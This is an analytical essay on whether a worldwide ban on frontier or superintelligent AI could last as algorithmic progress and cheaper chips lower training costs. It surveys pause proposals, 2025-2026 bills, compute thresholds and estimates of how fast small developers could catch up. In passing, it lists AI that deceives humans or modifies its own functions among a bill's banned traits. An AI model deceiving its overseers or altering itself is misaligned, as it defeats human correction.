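# Whether a permanent global halt on advanced AI could last as computing gets cheaper

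## What a permanent halt on advanced AI would mean

A permanent halt on advanced AI would be an enforced, worldwide stop to developing more capable AI systems, with no intention of resuming. Its supporters mainly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect nobody could control it. Most versions would allow ordinary AI products and stop work only on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

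If a permanent halt held, humanity would give up whatever advanced AI could have brought it, from new medicines to the settlement of other stars. If the halt failed, it would end at a time nobody chose, either through defection (someone develops the forbidden AI while others keep to the halt) or because the agreement fell apart. To be permanent, the halt would have to hold even as computing gets cheaper and AI methods improve, which may bring a project that only a few giant companies can afford today within reach of a small state, and later of a small firm.

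A possible way out of this dilemma is a halt that lasts long enough for researchers to make advanced AI safe, and that governments then deliberately end. Whether a proposal allows this depends on the kind of halt it calls for.

### Four things called a "pause"

A *fixed-term stop* ends on a set date. The best-known example is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, which called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A *conditional stop* ends when a condition is met, such as a regulator having written safety rules. An *indefinite stop* has no set date or condition for ending, and lasts until the people in charge decide to end it. A *permanent ban* is intended never to end.

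These labels describe the intent behind a halt, and events can turn one kind into another. Governments can renew a six-month halt until it has lasted a decade. A conditional halt is permanent in practice if nobody can pass its test. And since no legislature can bind its successors, a permanent ban lasts only as long as enough people support it.

As computing gets cheaper, how long a halt actually lasts matters more than whether it is called permanent. Six months of cheaper chips changes little about who can afford a frontier system, but thirty years could change it completely. A conditional halt therefore faces the same pressure as a permanent ban for as long as its conditions remain unmet, though its supporters can at least hope to meet them before falling costs make the halt fail.

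### Joy's "relinquishment"

Relinquishment means giving up a technology with no planned date for resuming. The term comes into this debate from Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in Wired magazine. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all of them could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, one such robot could become many. He considered moving beyond Earth and building defensive shields, and rejected both. He thought the only realistic course left was to refrain from developing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

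Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. In his account, the United States gave them up because they would take enormous effort to create but very little to duplicate, so inventing them would eventually arm rogue states and terrorists. Advanced AI is similar in that the first system of a given ability is expensive to build, while copies cost almost nothing.

Joy also saw why relinquishment would be hard. He expected that the dangerous technologies of the new century, unlike nuclear weapons, would require no large facilities or rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to build them. He has been wrong about AI so far. A frontier system still needs a vast data center, which is the main reason anyone thinks a halt could be enforced. But as computing gets cheaper, AI moves closer to the situation he feared.

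Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable, and said it gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. This is a problem for AI, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers of a permitted one. He accepted that inspection on the necessary scale would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and to blow the whistle on violations, even at great personal risk.

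### Why a halt that works might be a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of why a halt that succeeds too well could itself be a catastrophe. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The second category includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Humanity could stagnate because it collapses and never recovers, because it collapses repeatedly, or because progress levels off at a plateau. A permanent halt on advanced AI would risk a plateau, even if it killed nobody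 and the people living under it were content.

The case for calling a permanent halt a catastrophe rests on how large a future Bostrom thinks humanity could otherwise have. In his most cautious estimate, Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. All of those lives could still happen under an AI halt, but the halt might rule out his far larger estimates, which include the settlement of space and minds that run on computers. The argument is therefore strongest for readers who count it as a loss when possible future people never exist, and much weaker for those who care mainly about how well actual people live.

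A halt on AI also might not produce a plateau. If human scientists with narrower AI tools could still reach technological maturity, only more slowly, the halt would cause a delay rather than stagnation in Bostrom's sense. Stagnation becomes a concern again if the halt cannot stay confined to AI. As science advances, forbidden systems become easier to build, so enforcers must either slow computing and related sciences too or watch more people more closely. Someone who expects enforcement to spread in this way can fear stagnation without believing that progress requires superintelligence.

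The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that it is "not completely clear" what an existential catastrophe is, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice could determine whether a permanent ban on advanced AI counts as one. A ban looks catastrophic when measured by lost potential, because it closes off the best futures. Expected value also takes into account how probable each future is, so a ban could raise it if building superintelligence carried a high enough chance of extinction.

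A halt that breaks down after forty years cannot cause *permanent* stagnation, but the breakdown would have its own dangers. One is a possible overhang, in which hardware and methods accumulate unused during the halt and someone could apply them quickly once it ends.

### What campaigners and legislators now propose

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes a broader demand than the institute's 2023 letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition is conditional,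 but the statement does not specify who would judge the consensus or how. Experts disagree so sharply about the danger that a determined minority could keep the condition unmet for decades. In its press release the institute argued that AI tools could still help to solve pressing problems in the meantime. If so, the prohibition would give up fewer benefits than doing without advanced AI altogether.

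Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also halt other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who violated either the ban or the halt could face up to 20 years in prison.

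The permanent ban on superintelligence would also cover human-level AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The ban might therefore apply to products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about the human level. The bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive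 humans or to modify their own functions.

Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, it would bind only the United States. It would make a worldwide ban a goal of American policy, pursued through international agreements and export controls, but President Trump told the United Nations that same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March, would also impose a conditional stop, acting directly on hardware by halting the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards.

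In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill in September that had been drawn up by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI. The May draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security by neutralizing or getting around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Developing one intentionally or recklessly could bring a life sentence. The clauses that create this offense set no end date and no test for lifting it, but unlike the American sponsors, ControlAI does not call the prohibition permanent, so the bill is best read as an indefinite stop. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods", which leaves a later Parliament free to reconsider if the methods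 change.

The bill's prospects are also poor. Private members' bills very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 members of both Houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

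### Why enforcement starts with computing power

Under any of these stops, inspectors would have the best chance of catching a forbidden system while it is being trained. An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training builds the model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers using examples and feedback. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while a single copy of the finished model runs on a handful. The finished model is also a file that can be copied. If its developer publishes the parameters, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

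The size of a training run is measurable in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice training might use 40 percent of that. The run would then occupy some 1,700 H100s for 100 days, and the frontier runs of 2026 are far larger. Because data centers mix many kinds of chip, analysts often convert their total capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

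Lawmakers can turn this measure into a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a run requires monitoring or is illegal. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, also relies on such limits. These limits are practical because inspectors can count chips, whereas nobody can test how dangerous a model is before it exists, and ideas can cross borders without a trace. Very few companies can make the best chips, and large clusters of them draw enough electricity to be hard to hide.

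ControlAI's draft would turn this reasoning into law by requiring the government to list computing power as a "precursor resource", an essential input that officials can measure. Chip suppliers and data center operators that the government designates would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of forbidden work would have to report that suspicion.

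Two trends weaken this handle. One is the improving price-performance of hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys. The other is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that reduce the computation needed for a given capability. They combine in a simple formula:

cost of a given capability = FLOP required ÷ FLOP per dollar.

The cost of a training run is the FLOP it requires divided by the FLOP a dollar buys. Algorithmic progress reduces the first and cheaper hardware increases the second, so their effects multiply. If, to use invented numbers, price-performance doubled every two years and the FLOP required halved every year, the cost would halve every eight months. After ten years it would have halved 15 times, and a training run that once cost $1 billion would cost about $30,000.

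The two trends also weaken a compute threshold in different ways. Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a run above the limit. The rule still covers those runs, but inspectors have many more places to check. Better algorithms let a developer reach the forbidden capability with a run below the limit, where the rule does not apply. ControlAI's draft would also make it a crime to automate AI research, in order to slow the search for better algorithms. If algorithms keep improving, enforcers have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut brings smaller and more ordinary collections of computers under the law.

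## How fast the cost of training a given AI system is falling

To see how fast algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware together reduce the cost of a training run, let *a* be the factor by which the required computation falls each year, and *h* the factor by which the computation per dollar rises. Then

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (a × h)^t.

Turned round, the formula gives the time it takes for the cost to fall by a factor of G:

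t = ln G ÷ ln(a × h),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula covers only the final training run, but developers also use a lot of computing power before it. Most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), a review by a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Someone who copies known methods can skip many of those experiments, though probably not all, and still has to pay for staff and data.

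The formula also applies to a fixed level of capability, while the frontier normally advances. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer on a constant budget therefore falls further behind each year, because the leaders use the same improved algorithms and cheaper chips but also spend more. A halt would stop the frontier from advancing, so each fall in cost would let more people afford to match it.

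### Measuring algorithmic progress

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known historical estimate in 2024. They collected results from hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a statistical model in which every parameter and every word of training text counts for a little more each year. They found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year, or by half every eight months. The uncertainty is wide. With updated figures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year.

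That estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training has driven much of the progress since 2023.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the gains from post-training. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft treaty on compute limits. He picked a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, or standard tests, and found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training computation than any before. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the required computation fell. Across a dozen or so scores, the median fall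 was 16× a year and the weighted average was nearly 60×.

The individual trend lines vary widely. One implies a fall of about 2× a year and another 30,000×. A commenter argued that this spread discredits the method, and that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16× and 44×, and the commenter withdrew the point about the two models. The broader objection is still reasonable. The method picks out whichever model appears to have used the least computation, so a single underestimate can set the trend. Newer models may also be better prepared for the particular tests. After weighing other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

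Ho returned to the question in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He reviewed the published estimates and settled on about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×, but added that his answer might change from day to day.

Prices offer a rough check. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark result falls 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. These prices are for running models, not training them. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed at about 4× a year, in a remark quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

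### Why the estimates run from 1.6 to 60

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability that someone has already demonstrated. Catching up is easier than going first because followers know the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's output. Training on another model's output, called distillation, can greatly reduce the computation needed. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, using 3 percent of the training computation.

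The high estimates may apply to someone rebuilding a system that existed before the halt, because they can learn from that system. Someone trying to build the first superintelligence would have no such system to learn from. Distillation could still help them reach today's frontier cheaply, but from there they could advance only at the slower rate of original progress.

The term "algorithmic progress" is also confusing because it includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and model design by training models from every combination of seven yearly recipes and seven yearly collections of text, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the largest scale they tried, better data cut the required computation by a factor of 12, and better model design by 3.7. Both together came to only 1.57× a year. The collections were all public, so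 a small developer could download the better data. But this kind of progress may run out, since most of the gain came from filtering the same stock of web pages more carefully, and Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less.

Another low figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach found that by 2026 the winning entries had improved on the original 2019 methods by about 1.6× a year. Including gains from better data raises this to around 2.2× a year, though Gundlach admits the evidence for that is largely anecdotal.

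Those experiments are all tiny by the standards of commercial AI, and that may be the main reason their numbers are so low.

### Do small developers get the gains?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale. If so, this would help a halt last, because small-scale developers, who are the hardest to police, would benefit least from those gains.

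They began by training small models and removing one modern improvement at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and together they made less than a tenfold difference, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Next they compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

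Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3× a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips.

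Ho finds the argument plausible but warns that it rests on a very long extrapolation. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions concern training runs at least ten thousand times larger. The study also leaves out post-training and covers better data only through estimates from other papers.

Even if the finding is right, it protects a halt less than it first appears to, because the small developers that enforcers worry about could still get nearly all of the past improvements. Sixteen H100s running for a year can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, over ten times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues place the full 3,360-fold gain. The protection would come from future improvements, if the next big advance helps only above, say, 10^25 FLOP.

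The same paper also shows that the measured rate of improvement depends on the baseline, which is a problem for using a single value of *a* in the formula. A series of ever larger modern transformers seems to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a plain transformer, over which its advantage stays at a factor of two. A fast historical rate therefore does not guarantee that costs will keep falling. Past progress may have consisted of a couple of big jumps that larger budgets made look like a smooth curve.

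On the other hand, abilities have kept improving over periods when training computation hardly grew, as Epoch AI's essay points out, and scale cannot explain that improvement. For a developer with around 10^23 FLOP, a reasonable range for *a* is about 2 to 10. The bottom of the range fits a developer limited to public pre-training methods, and the top fits one who can also copy post-training techniques and learn from stronger models.

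### Cheaper chips

Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms, but the evidence for its rate of improvement is much better. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent, adjusted for inflation. The result rose by 49 percent a year (90 percent interval: 36 to 66 percent), which gives h = 1.49 and a doubling every 1.7 years. The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power.

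Price-performance improves in bursts. It grew by only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Between generations, the price of an existing chip changes little. Epoch puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

A small buyer may do somewhat worse than the average. Epoch prices the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outsider would pay. The figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets and leave out the cost of the servers around the chips.

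The series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover the memory shortage in 2026. Demand from AI data centers has made memory scarce, and AI chips need a lot of it. In December 2026 Android Authority reported a forecast by the market researcher IDC that the average smartphone would cost about 29 percent more in 2026. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed growth of 49 percent a year in November, but confirming whether that rate has held would require data on 2026 chip sales. Shortages usually end when manufacturers add capacity, so this one seems more likely to delay the trend than to reverse it. A value of 1.35 for *h*, just below Epoch's range, makes some allowance for the shortage.

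### Running a model is not training one

People can already run capable AI at home. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card's memory can hold a compressed model of up to about 40 billion parameters, so Epoch compared the scores of the best open-weight models below that size with those of the leading models. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six on a combined index, and twelve on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The twelve-month figure may be the most realistic, since developers of small models often tune them to well-known tests.

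Without the size limit, open-weight models are even closer to the frontier. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model then available with earlier frontier models. On average, the open-weight model matched the frontier of four months earlier, within statistical error, and scored strictly higher than the frontier of six months earlier. The true gap is probably wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for, and the leading companies do not release everything they have.

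Epoch AI concludes that any frontier AI capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That conclusion is about how finished models spread, and is little evidence of who could train one. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could run the finished model today, but they would need 29 years to train it.

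In *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A halt that took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model would cut off the supply of new models. The lag studies would then matter mainly for what they imply about existing models, which people would keep and could use to help train others.

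### Sixteen chips against a frontier run

Suppose a small company buys sixteen H100s, for about $416,000 at Epoch's 2025 price. Some sources, including Gundlach's essay, give an H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that ordinary training does not use. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the usable peak is half as high, or about 10^15. At 40 percent of the peak, a year's work comes to

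16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The target is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch lists it as the largest known training run, but the estimate is speculative, and companies may since have trained larger models without disclosing the details. The largest known data center, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could complete a training run of that size in about ten days. The company with sixteen chips falls short of the target by a factor of 2,500.

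Now hold its budget constant and let it buy newer chips as they appear. With a = 3 and h = 1.35,

t = ln 2,500 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) = 7.82 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 5.6 years.

With a = 10 the wait is about 3 years. The run itself then takes another year. Other published rates give these results:

| Yearly algorithmic progress (a) | Where the rate comes from | Years at h = 1.35 | Years at h = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, small models in the speedrun | 10.2 | 9.0 |
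| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | Ho's 2026 best guess for Epoch AI | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 20 | Scher, best guess | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from algorithms. Switching between the two hardware rates changes the answer by at most about a year. If a = 3, a year in which chips got no cheaper would delay the company by less than three months.

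Because the gains compound, the starting assumptions matter less than one might expect. In the 5.6-year case, a buyer with ten times the money could train the system about 20 months sooner. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers already do, doubles the speed of the chips and saves six months. If the dangerous system needed a hundred times more computation than Grok 4, the wait would grow by a little over three years. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so this is perhaps the least certain number in the example, but even a hundredfold error moves the date by less than the choice between a = 1.6 and a = 3.

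The calculation also assumes that money limits the company. If a law instead capped its computing power at the equivalent of sixteen H100s, newer chips would not help. Only better algorithms could close the gap, which would take 7.1 years if they improved 3× a year and 3.4 years at 10×.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong open-weight model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected that within a year someone would match its score with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is almost exactly what sixteen H100s can do in a year. The commenter who had called the method unreliable forecast 3 × 10^23.

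All of these dates assume that algorithms and chips keep improving at their recent pace, which a worldwide ban might well prevent.

### Is there a floor?

The formula cannot hold forever, because it implies that training a frontier system will eventually cost less than a cent. The prospects for a halt depend on whether costs stop falling before or after small groups can afford a dangerous system.

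The human brain gives some idea of how far algorithms could go. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated its computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He used several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons and estimating how much computation each might represent. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second, about the peak speed of a single H100 chip, is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent.

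A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second for thirty years performs about 10^24 FLOP. If that is what it takes to train a capable adult, it is one five-hundredth of what was used to train Grok 4. In the 5.6-year version of the example, algorithmic progress cuts the requirement to almost exactly this level. In the 3-year version, it cuts the requirement to about half this level, which would require methods that learn more efficiently than people do.

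A better design might need less computing than the brain, so the brain does not set a strict lower limit. But the comparison may also understate the cost of training. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and an AI developer might have to pay for some equivalent of that search. The genome that passes on the results holds less than a gigabyte of data, which suggests there isn't a huge amount to copy, but finding it could still be very expensive.

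Chips have a firmer limit. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon processors could become roughly 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. This limit does not yet keep prices up, because electricity is a minor expense. An H100 costs $26,000 to buy and draws up to 700 watts, which comes to around $600 of electricity a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If chips became very cheap, though, electricity would set the minimum cost of a training run. At the H100's efficiency, the electricity for a run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, costs about $25 million. With chips 200 times as efficient, it would cost about $120,000, which a small company could in principle afford, even without further progress in algorithms.

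The limits would protect a halt best if the brain's computation were near the upper end of Carlsmith's estimates and no algorithm could match the brain with less. At 10^17 FLOP a second, thirty years of learning is about 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times what the sixteen chips can do in a year. Hardware improvements alone would have to close that gap, which would take about 16 years at 49 percent a year.

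## Whether costs would keep falling under a ban

The rates in the sixteen-chip example come from a world that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Some of that money pays for experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some goes to chipmakers, who use it to develop the next generation of chips. A worldwide ban on frontier AI would reduce both kinds of spending, so *a* and *h* would both fall. If they fell to 1, meaning no progress, the company with sixteen chips would never catch up with Grok 4.

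### Algorithms as a product of computing power

Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying out ideas, and trying them out takes chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model with two equations. They measure AI ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this figure. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. The second describes how fast *A* improves:

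dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth of experiments would therefore halve the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

A ban might stop the growth of experiments entirely. With *E* constant, the equation gives

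improvement after t years = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β),

where *g* is the growth rate at the start, or ln *a*. This is far slower than exponential growth. Suppose algorithms were improving 3× a year when the halt began. If β is 1, they improve 12-fold over the next ten years, compared with 59,000-fold at the old rate. If β is 0.4, they improve about 70-fold. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 at OpenAI, but β by itself is much less certain.

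Their own forecasts assume a milder case, in which OpenAI's computing power grows as the company projects, with growth slowing from about 2028. AI systems then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

AI is already ahead of these dates. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the older trend. If the growth of computing power did not speed up to match, something else must be contributing, and an obvious candidate is the research that AI systems now do themselves. The model leaves this research out because, in the model, only experiments limit algorithmic progress. If human researchers are added, halving the growth of computing power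 still slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent, instead of 50.

Whitfill and colleagues also checked the model against two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained using the same methods. As predicted, time horizons rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families. But this result supports only the first equation, and a ban's effect on algorithms depends on the second.

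The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, roughly estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times the computing power for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort. If the same ratio holds for cuts, a tenfold cut in experiments would slow algorithmic progress from 3× a year to about 1.55×, and a hundredfold cut would slow it to about 1.2×. The estimate is meant for modest changes from today's level, so the hundredfold figure is less reliable.

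The timing of a freeze also matters. In a run of the group's forecasting model from before the group shortened its timelines in November, freezing computing power at the start of 2027 delayed fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Freezing it at the start of 2029 delayed that milestone by only about a year, because researchers already had most of the chips they needed by then.

### How much research fits under a cap

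Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) comes closest to testing how research would fare under strict limits. Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then asked how many of the 36 projects would have fitted under various caps.

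About half of the algorithmic improvements Peter Barnett studied could have been developed under a cap of eight H100 chips. About half could also have been developed under a cap on total operations, set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still take a lot of chips. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal limits on research.

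This method counts every improvement equally, although a few have mattered far more than the rest. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) estimates that perhaps 99 percent of the total gain has come from advances that help mainly at large scale. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested three improvements that also help small models and found that the three together reduced the required computation only about 3.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers without large computers may miss the best ideas, because those ideas look unremarkable in small experiments.

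The history of the transformer, the most valuable of these advances, complicates that argument. Peter Barnett estimates that its inventors used eight Nvidia P100 chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all. The eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, so the project would have been well under either cap. Developers needed far more computing power only later, to get the full benefit of the transformer. A cap could therefore delay the use of the next big advance without preventing anyone from finding it.

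Peter Barnett's figures may understate the effect of a cap. They leave out failed experiments and, in many cases, later work confirming that an idea works in larger models. The computation used to develop new improvements has also grown about 2.5× a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, and a cap of eight H100s would rule out much more than half of new improvements.

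On the other hand, researchers would adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that today's algorithms suit large training runs partly because developers expected to have ever more chips. Under a lasting limit, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Export controls have already had some of this effect in China. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. However, Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective improvements work best at scale, so they would help a company with sixteen chips less than one with thousands.

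The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how fast research might go on very little hardware, since every entry has to run on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. METR (2026) sorted the 77 record-breaking entries by the source of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from outside research made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of outside ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented within the contest 1.6 times.

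During a worldwide halt, the contestants would soon run out of new outside ideas to borrow. The ideas they invented themselves amount to about 1.3× a year, which is a reasonable guess for *a* in a small, isolated research community. This might be too low, because the contest had just 36 contributors and its later entries relied more on original ideas. It might also be too high, because some of the tricks probably work only on very small models.

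### Who would still pay for better chips

AI has become the chip industry's most lucrative market. In its fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of about $115 billion from data centers and $11 billion from gaming. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI uses about half of the available memory capacity.

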